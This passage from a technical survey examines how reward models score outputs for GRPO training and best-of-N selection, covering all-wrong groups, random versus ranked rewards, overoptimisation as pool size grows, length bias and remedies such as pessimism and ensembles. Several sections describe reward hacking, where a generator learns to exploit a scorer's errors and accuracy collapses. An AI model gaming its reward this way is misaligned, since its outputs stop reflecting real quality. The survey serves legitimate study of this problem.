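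These results may be too optimistic for stored pools, because Ficek and colleagues deliberately chose programs with very different pass rates, and eight failed programs from one generator could be much more alike. On the other hand, the share of tests passed is an imperfect measure of quality, and it favours methods that write tests. A program that fails every test because of one wrong character may be closer to correct than one that passes half of them by returning a constant. Ficek and colleagues also suggest that the ranking of incorrect programs is partly subjective.

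The same difficulty arises in maths. *DuaShepherd* (2025) combines a score for whether the steps are correct with a score for whether they are likely to lead to the right answer. The two scores had a correlation of 0.71 for correct solutions but only 0.39 for incorrect ones. Two reasonable definitions of a better solution can therefore produce quite different rankings when every solution in a group is wrong.

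### Better reasoning or better style

Models that explicitly assess reasoning can find real differences between equally graded outputs. Jia and colleagues had a 20-billion-parameter judge rank correct answers by their reasoning. Training on these rankings made correct answers with inconsistent reasoning much rarer. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when training generative reward models to choose the better of two responses. Such a model can pick the right response half the time by guessing, so a correct verdict may come with a poor critique.

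Li and colleagues therefore gave correct verdicts an extra reward for the quality of the critique. A second model lists the points that a good critique should cover and labels each one as covered, missing or misstated. With $m$ points covered, $u$ missing and $e$ misstated, the quality score is

$$\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

A critique that covers three of four points and omits the fourth scores 0.86. A critique that covers one point, omits two and misstates the fourth scores 0.33. Both would get the same reward if only the verdict counted.

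With Gemma3-12B, adding this score reduced the share of correct verdicts that came with unreliable critiques from 25.8% to 17.1%. GPT-5.5 judged reliability by comparing the critiques with human ones. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 68.2% to 70.3%. But the model that supplied the quality score was trained on 12,000 human critiques, so these results are not evidence that an ordinary reward model's single number measures reasoning.

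A scorer trained only on final answers could rely on how a solution reads. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) removed parts of the scorer's input and measured how much the ranking changed. Removing the question changed the ranking least. The study concludes that the scorers rely more on whether the reasoning is internally consistent than on whether it answers the question. When every answer in a group is wrong, such a scorer may prefer a well-written solution to the wrong problem over a clumsily written solution to the right problem with a single mistake.

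Length is another possible cue. Niu and colleagues think reward models are biased towards long answers, so their method puts shorter correct outputs first.

Training can also strengthen irrelevant cues that a reward model responds to. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with the reward model alone, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then almost to zero. HERO's limits guard against this in mixed groups, but not in all-wrong groups, which have no correct output to rank above the rest.

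### What HERO's training results can show

Tao and colleagues trained two generators, Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, with HERO and with each of its two signals alone. They first fine-tuned each generator on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, then ran GRPO on 2,000 problems whose answers were easy to check, 2,000 whose answers were hard to check, or 1,000 of each. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy (%) on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and on two where a language model compared the answers with references.

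| Training problems | Test answers | Reward model alone | Checker alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | **62.0** |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | **66.3** |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | **56.8** |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | **56.5** |
| Both | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | **58.8** |
| Both | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | **64.1** |

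Before GRPO, the fine-tuned generator scored 48.2% on the easily checked benchmarks and 47.1% on the others. With OctoThinker, HERO also had the highest average in all six comparisons, beating the better of the two single signals by 2.0 to 5.6 points. HERO was therefore a better training reward than either signal alone in these tests, but the reason is less clear.

If HERO helped mainly by finding correct answers that the checker had rejected, it should help most when the training problems are hard to check. On the hard-to-check benchmarks, this was true for OctoThinker but not for Qwen. With OctoThinker, HERO's lead over the checker alone was 2.3 points after training on easily checked problems and 6.8 points after training on hard-to-check ones. With Qwen, the leads were 9.2 and 2.3 points.

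Tao and colleagues also trained Qwen on weighted sums of the checker's grade and the reward model's score. Three weightings reached 55.9% to 58.7% on the easily checked benchmarks, about the same as the checker alone. Yet if GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these sums give exactly the same advantages as HERO in a uniform group, because both methods only shift and rescale the reward model's scores there.

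In that case, ranking outputs within uniform groups can't explain why HERO beat the weighted sums. The difference must come from mixed groups, where HERO always rewards correct outputs more than wrong ones. The rankings may still have helped, because a weighted sum could gain from uniform groups and lose as much in mixed ones. But we can't tell from HERO's overall results how much the rankings contributed.

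Tao and colleagues' ablations, which removed or changed one part of HERO at a time, suggest that scores matter more among failed outputs than among passed ones. Varying rewards only among failed outputs gave 61.4% on the easily checked benchmarks and 68.4% on hard-to-check answers. The alternative, apparently varying them only among passed outputs, gave 59.4% and 62.2%. This test also doesn't isolate uniform groups, because the rewards for failed outputs vary in mixed groups too.

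The "hard-to-verify" figures in the ablations appear to come from one benchmark instead of two. The full method's figure is 73.2%, which matches its accuracy on the 250-problem benchmark alone, while its average over both benchmarks is 66.3%. With 250 problems and an accuracy of about 70%, the difference between two independent results has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 6.2-point lead for failed outputs is weak evidence at best. The increase from 69.4% to 73.2% with HERO's prompt weight could easily be chance.

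Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one made little difference. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 62.8% on the easily checked benchmarks and fell from 73.2% to 71.4% on the other benchmark. This supports using a small scorer. The smaller model may already rank outputs well enough, or the accuracy of the ranking may matter little.

### Comparing rankings with random rewards

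If any difference in reward within a uniform group helps training, random rewards should help too. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that fix bugs in software projects. The agent, based on Qwen3-14B, judges pairs of its own attempts that had the same test result. It sees a reference fix only while judging. The method turns these comparisons into a ranking and adds between −0.15 and 0.15 to the reward of each failed attempt.

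The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified, in percent.

| Training reward | Average success per attempt | At least one success in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 31.0 | 45.0 |
| Tests and random rewards | 30.9 | 42.8 |
| Tests and ranking of passed attempts | 32.0 | 44.0 |
| Tests and ranking of all attempts | 33.1 | 44.6 |
| Tests and ranking of failed attempts | **33.2** | **46.6** |

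The rankings helped, while random rewards of the same size did not. This is the clearest evidence here that a ranking of outputs with the same grade can carry useful information. As with HERO, ranking failed attempts helped more than ranking passed ones. The gain of 2.2 points is about 11 of the 500 tasks. Each figure is an average of three evaluation runs, and this averaging doesn't account for differences between training runs.

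The method also ignores attempts whose scores are within half a standard deviation of the average. Removing this rule and a related smoothing step lowered success from 33.2% to 32.0%. The rule avoids rewarding small differences within a group, but it can't detect when all of a group's scores are nearly equal, because it first rescales them by their own spread.

Wu and colleagues' result doesn't directly apply to small reward models. Their judge has 14 billion parameters and can compare each attempt with a known fix, whereas a reward model normally sees only the task and the output. HERO's ablations don't include a comparison with random scores.

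### Training signals without a ranking

Some methods deal with uniform groups without ranking the outputs. The simplest is to discard such groups and sample new prompts, which adds no noisy rewards but requires more generation. Another method, GRESO, predicts from earlier results which prompts will give uniform groups and skips those prompts before generating outputs.

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, keep the groups and use them in a method called RL-ZVP. It encourages every output in an all-correct group and discourages every output in an all-wrong one. The size of the advantage depends on entropy, which measures how uncertain the generator was about each token. For a token with entropy $H$, the advantage is

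$$0.1\,H \;\;\text{(all correct)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad -0.1\,(H_{\max} - H) \;\;\text{(all wrong)},$$

where $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy in that output. If $H_{\max}$ is 3, a token with entropy 2 gets 0.2 in a correct output and −0.1 in a wrong one. A token that the generator was certain about gets 0 and −0.3. The aim is to reinforce the points where the generator chose between lines of reasoning, without punishing it too much for exploring. The formula doesn't assess which output is better.

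Le and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base with the same number of weight updates for each method in the table. Accuracy is the average over six maths benchmarks, and the number of generated outputs is relative to ordinary GRPO.

| Method | Outputs, 1.7B | Accuracy, 1.7B | Outputs, 8B | Accuracy, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0× | 31.1% | 1.0× | 49.9% |
| Discard and resample | 2.5× | 32.9% | 5.3× | 49.6% |
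| Predict and skip | 1.6× | 32.4% | 4.0× | 49.0% |
| RL-ZVP | 1.0× | **33.9%** | 1.0× | **55.1%** |

Discarding and resampling was worse when generation was limited. At the larger scale, the 8B model reached only 35.1% with 1.5 times as many outputs as GRPO. It solved so few problems at first that this budget yielded 32 weight updates, compared with 1,056 for GRPO.

RL-ZVP's gains depended on its scaling factor. With a factor of 0.1, the 1.7B model averaged 49.9% on three benchmarks, compared with 46.8% for GRPO. The advantage disappeared with a factor of 0.05, and the average fell to 45.8% with 0.3. Le and colleagues also report the best checkpoint on several of the test benchmarks, so the absolute accuracies are somewhat inflated.

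*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) restores non-zero advantages by adding made-up reward values to uniform groups. The paper's method, AVSPO, uses these values only to calculate the mean and standard deviation. Suppose 56% of the groups in a batch are uniform, which is enough to trigger the method at its starting threshold. AVSPO then adds six values to each uniform group of eight. If all eight outputs are wrong, the added values run from about 0.017 to 0.1, and every output gets an advantage of −0.73. If all eight are correct, the added values lie between 0 and 1, and every output gets +0.73.

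He and colleagues report that AVSPO improved accuracy by 4 to 6 points over GRPO for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They also report that it reduced the share of groups without a training signal by 58% to 63%, but it is designed to do this whatever the outputs contain. The accuracy gains are surprising because Le and colleagues tested almost the same signal without seeing such gains. When they replaced the entropy-based advantages with plain +1 and −1, accuracy was 46.9%, about the same as GRPO's 46.8%. The two studies used different models, training problems and rules for when to intervene, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

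When every output in a group is wrong, Li and colleagues have the model revise one of them, using notes on the points it missed. If the revision gives the right verdict, it replaces the failed output, so the group then contains both right and wrong outputs. Without this step, average accuracy on the seven benchmarks fell from 70.3% to 69.3%. The new contrast within the group comes from a verdict that agrees with the known preference, so it doesn't depend on ranking the failures.

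The gains from RL-ZVP and AVSPO show that better results after training don't prove that a ranking was informative, because a method that treats every output in the group the same may do as well. Neither method helps with selection, though, since giving eight tied programs the same advantage leaves them tied.

### A decisive test

A decisive test would first check whether the scores are right within uniform groups. The groups should come from the generator's own training prompts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on training set examples predicted the trained generator's performance much better than the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark.

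The outputs would then need stricter labels than the checker's. People could re-check rejected maths answers, and full test suites could grade programs that had passed the same few tests. For outputs with correct answers, graders who don't know the scores could compare the reasoning. The reward model would be judged by how often it prefers the better of two outputs from the same group, compared with simple rules such as choosing the shorter one. With one pair from each of 1,000 groups, the standard error would be at most 1.6 percentage points, so a success rate of 55% would be distinguishable from chance.

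Outputs that really are wrong have no such label. One way to measure their quality would be to cut each solution off partway, have the generator continue it many times, and count how often the continuations reach the correct answer. A useful score should be higher for solutions whose continuations succeed more often.

The second part would compare training runs that differ only in how they treat uniform groups. One version would give these groups zero advantages, and another would use the reward model's scores. A third would shuffle those scores among the outputs in each group, which keeps the advantages the same size but removes any information about which output is better. A fourth would give every output in a group the same advantage, positive if all were correct and negative if all were wrong. Each version would need several runs, because the published gains are often only a few points.

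If the real scores beat the shuffled ones, the ranking carries useful information. If equal advantages work as well as the real scores, the ranking isn't needed for training. The results should be reported separately for all-wrong and all-correct groups and for different stages of training, since the value of partial credit may vary. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* cites earlier work in which partial credit helped a generator that almost never produced a fully correct output, provided that training later switched to pass-or-fail rewards.

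## How selection fails as the pool grows or the data shift

Best-of-N returns the output with the highest score, which can be high because the output is good or because the scorer made a mistake. Suppose 1% of a generator's outputs for some prompt are wrong but score above all the others. Best-of-N then returns a wrong output whenever its pool of $N$ independent samples contains at least one of these. The probability of this is $1 - 0.99^N$, which is 7.7% for a pool of 8 and 72% for a pool of 128.

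A larger pool is also more likely to contain a correct output, so accuracy can rise before it falls. Suppose 20% of the outputs are correct, and the scorer ranks them above all the other wrong ones. Best-of-N then succeeds when the pool holds at least one correct output and none of the overrated ones, which has probability

$$0.99^N - 0.79^N.$$

Accuracy rises from 20% with a single sample to 77% with a pool of 8 and peaks at 83% with 14. It then drops to 72% with 32 and 28% with 128.

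Real scorers make such errors. The code scorer that Orlanski and colleagues tested ranked programs with one-character bugs too high, and general reward models did worse with larger pools on some of the personalised writing tasks. A single overrated output can win best-of-N but rarely wins a majority vote, which is one reason best-of-N often does worse than voting.

Whether accuracy falls depends on the scorer. Zhang and colleagues ran ten reward models, all of which output plain numbers, on pools of 32, 64 and 128 solutions. On GSM8K, going from 32 to 128 raised accuracy for five models and lowered it for the other five. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the ten.

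| Scorer | GSM8K, 32 | GSM8K, 128 | MATH500, 32 | MATH500, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 94.5 | 95.4 | 65.2 | 70.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 91.2 | 91.5 | 54.6 | 55.4 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 77.9 | 73.4 | 45.6 | 46.6 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 70.0 | 62.5 | 38.8 | 33.8 |

The scorers that were weakest with 32 solutions tended to lose the most.

### How far best-of-N moves from the generator

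Best-of-N returns high-scoring outputs more often than the generator writes them. The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output that best-of-N returns, take the logarithm of how many times likelier best-of-N makes it than the generator does, then average. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the bound

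$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With natural logarithms, the bound is 0 for one sample, 1.2 for 8, 3.9 for 128 and 8.0 for 8,192.

Let $u$ be the share of the generator's outputs that score below a given output. If there are no ties, best-of-N makes that output $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely, because the other $N-1$ samples must all score lower. Across the outputs best-of-N returns, $\log u$ averages $-1/N$, so the logarithm of this factor averages $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is the formula.

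The true divergence can be much smaller than the formula's value if the generator has few distinct outputs. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the divergence levels off while the formula's value keeps growing. With two equally likely outputs, for instance, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

The formula doesn't depend on how good the scorer is. Random scores move best-of-N exactly as far from the generator as perfect scores do, so the distance doesn't indicate whether selection improved quality.

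The ratio $N u^{N-1}$ is never more than $N$, so outputs that make up 1% of the generator's samples can make up at most 8% of best-of-8 choices. The overrated outputs above come close to that limit, at 7.7%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, selection within a divergence of $K$ can raise average quality by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For a pool of 8, this limit is $1.55\sigma$, and a perfect scorer would gain $1.42\sigma$.

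### The rise and fall in measured quality

Researchers call the decline *overoptimisation* or reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They used it to label pairs of outputs from a GPT-3 generator, then trained scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they selected outputs with the small scorers and graded them with the large model.

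With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the improvement in the large model's score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 outputs, then confirmed it on pools of up to 60,000. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If quality peaks with about 19 outputs, for example, selection stops being better than a single sample only at about 8,100. By this formula, a pool somewhat larger than the best size does little harm.

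Larger scorers and more training data gave better results. Scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. All these results measure agreement with a larger reward model, which can have its own faults.

For quality to fall as the pool grows, the errors must be concentrated among the highest scores, as in the 1% example. Ordinary noise would not cause the decline. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that an output's expected quality then rises in proportion to its score, with a slope equal to quality's share of the total variance. If noise makes up half the variance, half of any increase in score is, on average, a real increase in quality,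 however large the pool.

Aouad and colleagues examined how the peak depends on training data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters chose from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. As the number of training comparisons $M$ grew from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain increased linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, that 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest scorer, a line in $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but returns diminish strongly either way.

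Their theory also suggests how large a pool a scorer can support. The divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. Since the divergence is roughly $\log N - 1$, the useful pool size grows in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The theory doesn't give a specific pool size, because nobody knows how many comparisons are relevant to a new prompt.

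### When best-of-N is the wrong rule

A smaller pool is the simplest remedy. For a stored pool it costs nothing to run, because the selector can score a random subset, but finding the right size requires labelled examples. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask whether the right size is enough. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, they bound the gap between best-of-N and a better generator, up to a constant factor, by

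$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon^2$ is the scorer's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary outputs, and $C$ measures how rarely the generator writes what the better generator would. The first term shrinks as the pool becomes more likely to contain a good output. The second grows because best-of-N can make a misjudged output up to $N$ times as common, which can raise the mean squared error on the chosen output to as much as $N\varepsilon^2$.

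Even with the best choice of $N$, the gap shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ in the worst case, while the best possible method achieves $\varepsilon$. Cutting the scorer's error to an eighth would then cut the gap to a quarter instead of an eighth. This disadvantage largely disappears for tasks with only right and wrong answers. If a fifth of outputs are correct, a generator that always answered correctly could produce each correct output five times as often. When no output has to become more than five times as likely, a well-chosen $N$ is nearly optimal.

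Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, that sometimes chooses an output other than the highest-scoring one. It finds a cut-off $\lambda$ at which $\max(0, r_i - \lambda)/\beta$ averages 1 over the pool, where $r_i$ is the score of output $i$, then picks outputs with probabilities proportional to that quantity. If four outputs score 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.75. The first output has a 62.5% chance of selection, the second has 37.5%, and the others have none. A larger $\beta$ spreads the probability more widely. For a fixed $\beta$, the method can raise an output's probability above the model's own by only a limited factor, and that limit doesn't grow with the pool.

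Huang and colleagues sampled about 20,000 responses per prompt and compared the two rules on random subsets of these. The table gives the percentage improvement with pools of 8,192 responses over a single sample from Phi-3-Mini. The MMLU questions cover maths and chemistry.

| Scorer | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 |
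| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 |
| ARMO-RM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 |

Pessimism clearly helped on GSM8K with the weakest scorer and made little difference there with the two strongest. The MMLU figures have margins of error of about 5 to 6 points, so most of those differences could be chance. The comparison also favours pessimism, which was given its best value of $\beta$, while best-of-N had to use all 8,192 outputs. On a stored pool, pessimism adds only a sort to the computation, so its main extra requirement is labelled data for choosing $\beta$.

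Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-N in their reply, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They judge a method by its win rate, which is how often its choice beats an ordinary sample from the generator. They measure the scorer's error by how often it ranks two ordinary outputs in the wrong order. Under these definitions, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal, and Huang and colleagues' method can be arbitrarily worse.

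The two results measure different things. A win rate counts a slightly worse choice and a disastrous one as the same loss, so it suits a comparison of writing styles better than a task where a rare bad choice does serious harm. In both papers, best-of-N fails when $N$ is too large. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a version that penalises making outputs more than $M$ times as likely as the generator does, and they prove that its performance doesn't decline as the pool grows.

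### What caution gains and costs

Such a limit helps in the 1% example. Suppose the output is chosen at random from the top eighth of a large pool instead of always being the top one. That eighth is 12.5% of the pool, made up of the overrated 1% and another 11.5% that are correct, so the choice is correct 92% of the time, compared with 28% for best-of-128.

On a hard prompt, the same caution lowers the success rate. If only 2% of outputs are correct, the top eighth is mostly wrong, and a random pick from it succeeds 16% of the time, compared with 39% for best-of-54. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) similarly argues that when scores are closely bunched, with few far above the rest, too much caution makes the method unlikely to find a noticeably better response.

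Soft best-of-N also softens the choice by picking each output with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r_i}$, so a larger $\beta$ brings it closer to ordinary best-of-N. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidates. No single $\beta$ was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scorer error. The paper describes the benefit as modest.

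Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of unusual outputs. They train a small network on ordinary outputs from the generator to predict the reward model's internal vectors. The network predicts poorly on outputs unlike its training data, so they use its squared error as a penalty on the score. Training it requires prompts and sampled outputs but no correctness labels.

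They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and the OASST reward model, and trained the predictor only on GSM8K. The table gives each rule's percentage accuracy at its peak over all pool sizes and with 512 outputs.

| Rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Score with penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
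| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two datasets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most predictable output worked best. The penalty probably acts somewhat like a vote there, because it favours typical outputs.

The penalty needs two more forward passes per output. Yu and colleagues estimate that this takes about the same order of compute as scoring itself, which is small next to generation. The penalty also needs enough weight to improve accuracy much. In a separate test on GSM8K with 512 outputs, accuracy was 71.2% without the penalty, 72.5% with a weight of 0.2, and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8.

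### Stopping early and adding scorers

Taking the first output that is good enough, instead of the best of a fixed number, also changes how errors affect the result. In the example with 20% correct and 1% overrated outputs, suppose the selector accepts the first output that scores at least as high as a typical correct one. Its choice is correct 95% of the time, because correct outputs are 20 times as common as overrated ones. The threshold is hard to choose, however, and if it is above the scores of the correct outputs, only overrated ones can pass.

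*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) uses early stopping to generate fewer samples. The ideal rule stops when the expected improvement from one more sample is smaller than a fixed penalty for generating it. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the penalty is 0.005, the rule stops at the first score above 0.9, after ten samples on average. In practice, the method estimates the distribution of high scores from the samples so far.

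The early-stopping method needed 15% to 35% fewer samples than best-of-N to reach the same target in tests with four generators of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. But that target was the reward model's own score, so the result doesn't show that stopping early avoids overrated outputs. The method also uses an estimate of the 99th percentile of scores as its benchmark, and in the example the overrated outputs begin at that percentile. For a stored pool, stopping early saves only scoring time, because the outputs have already been generated.

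Using several scorers can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose two scorers each overrate 1% of outputs independently, and the selector uses the lower of their two scores. Both then overrate the same output only 0.01% of the time, and the chance that a pool of 128 contains such an output is about 1.3%, compared with 72% for a single scorer. If the scorers share half their mistakes, the chance is 47%. Scorers trained on the same labels are likely to share many mistakes.

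Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the known remedies, citing Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues. Eisenstein and colleagues state in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Scoring compute grows in proportion to the number of scorers, so four small scorers would take about 8% of generation compute if each took the 2% that Montgomery and colleagues measured for one.

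### New domains and new generators

In Huang and colleagues' theory, the error $\varepsilon$ is an average over one generator's outputs for one prompt, so a different generator or kind of prompt can change it even if the scorer stays the same. Pan and colleagues add that small changes in wording can shift a score substantially, because the reworded text may be unlike anything in the scorer's training data.

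Results under domain shift are mixed. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* used two maths-trained versions of Qwen-2.5-7B to choose among eight solutions to logic problems. On the FOLIO dataset, they picked correct answers 51.2% and 52.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the untrained model. But averaged over seven datasets, they reached 61.0% and 60.1%, compared with 56.7% for the untrained model and 61.5% for a scorer trained on logic.

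Transfer in the other direction, from logic to maths, was weak. Training a Llama scorer on 20,000 logic examples raised its average score for finding errors in maths solutions from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100. That test measures error-finding rather than selection, so it is only indirect evidence about best-of-N.

A scorer can fail on a new generator's outputs even within one domain. Gan and colleagues tried a conventional step scorer on a reasoning model's maths answers, and it chose worse than a random pick. The direct remedy is to label some of the new generator's outputs, check that the scorer beats both a single sample and majority vote on them, and retrain it if it doesn't. The labels are easy to get where a checker exists, but for open-ended writing they require people or a stronger model.

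### The preference for long answers

Selection can amplify even a weak bias toward length. Suppose scores and lengths are both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3. The highest-scoring of 8 outputs is then on average 0.43 standard deviations longer than the mean, and the highest-scoring of 128 is 0.78 longer. This is harmless if longer answers are better, but otherwise a larger pool mostly makes the selected output longer.

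One remedy is to sort correct outputs by length before applying the reward model's ranking, as Niu and colleagues do in training. Sorting takes almost no compute, but it overrides the reward model's scores whenever the lengths differ enough. It could remove the better answers on a task where a full explanation is valuable.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a generator directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective didn't relieve overoptimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was not the only feature the models exploited. There seems to be no published measurement of how the length of the output a small scorer picks changes as it chooses from larger subsets of a fixed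 pool. This would be easy to measure with only the stored texts and their scores.

### Hopeless pools and scores from different prompts

Best-of-N returns an answer even when the pool contains no correct output. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, the 2026 paper that introduced ADAP, 33 of the 60 maths problems had no correct solution among 512 attempts. A system could decline to answer when the top score is low, but this becomes less reliable as the pool grows. If 1% of wrong outputs score as high as correct ones, 72% of pools of 128 wrong outputs contain at least one such output.

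A fixed cut-off also requires scores that mean the same thing for every prompt. Kalayci and colleagues plotted the median reward for 100 prompts with a single reward model and found large differences. To compare prompts, they convert a score $v$ to

$$\min\left(\frac{2e^{v}}{e^{v}+e^{\kappa}},\; 1\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is the estimated 99th percentile of scores for that prompt. A score at or above $\kappa$ becomes 1, and a score one unit below it becomes 0.54. This needs enough samples per prompt to estimate $\kappa$, which a stored pool can supply.

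Converting scores to values relative to each pool hides whether the pool contains any correct answers, because the best of 128 wrong answers also gets a value near 1. Detecting pools with no correct answers requires calibrating raw scores against labelled prompts, including some that the generator can't solve. It appears that no one has measured how reliably a small reward model's top score identifies these pools.

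### One reward model for training and selection

A generator trained on a reward model's scores has learned to produce outputs that the model rates highly, including some it overrates. If training raises the share of overrated outputs from 1% to 5%, the chance that a pool of eight contains at least one rises from 7.7% to 34%. The distance formula omits this effect because it measures only how far selection shifts outputs from the trained generator, not the shift caused by training.

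Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning and best-of-N against the same scorers. For a given change in quality, reinforcement learning moved much further from the original generator as measured by KL divergence, so they conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. When they plotted quality against the small scorer's score instead, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak quality. Because they ran the methods separately, their results don't show what happens when best-of-N is applied after reinforcement learning.

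Fanconi and colleagues made the closest measurement. They trained generators with rewards from a learned scorer, then used the same scorer to select among the generators' outputs, and it beat a random pick in 26 of 27 settings. Reusing a scorer therefore doesn't always make its scores useless. But they didn't compare it with a second scorer that had played no part in training, and no published test seems to make that comparison on the same stored pool.

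The natural remedy is to select with a second scorer, separate from the reward model used to train the generator. It is less likely to share the errors the generator has learned to exploit, especially if its labels come from a different source. It requires another training run and another set of labels, preferably on outputs from the trained generator. Selecting with it then takes no more compute than reusing the original reward model, if the two are the same size.
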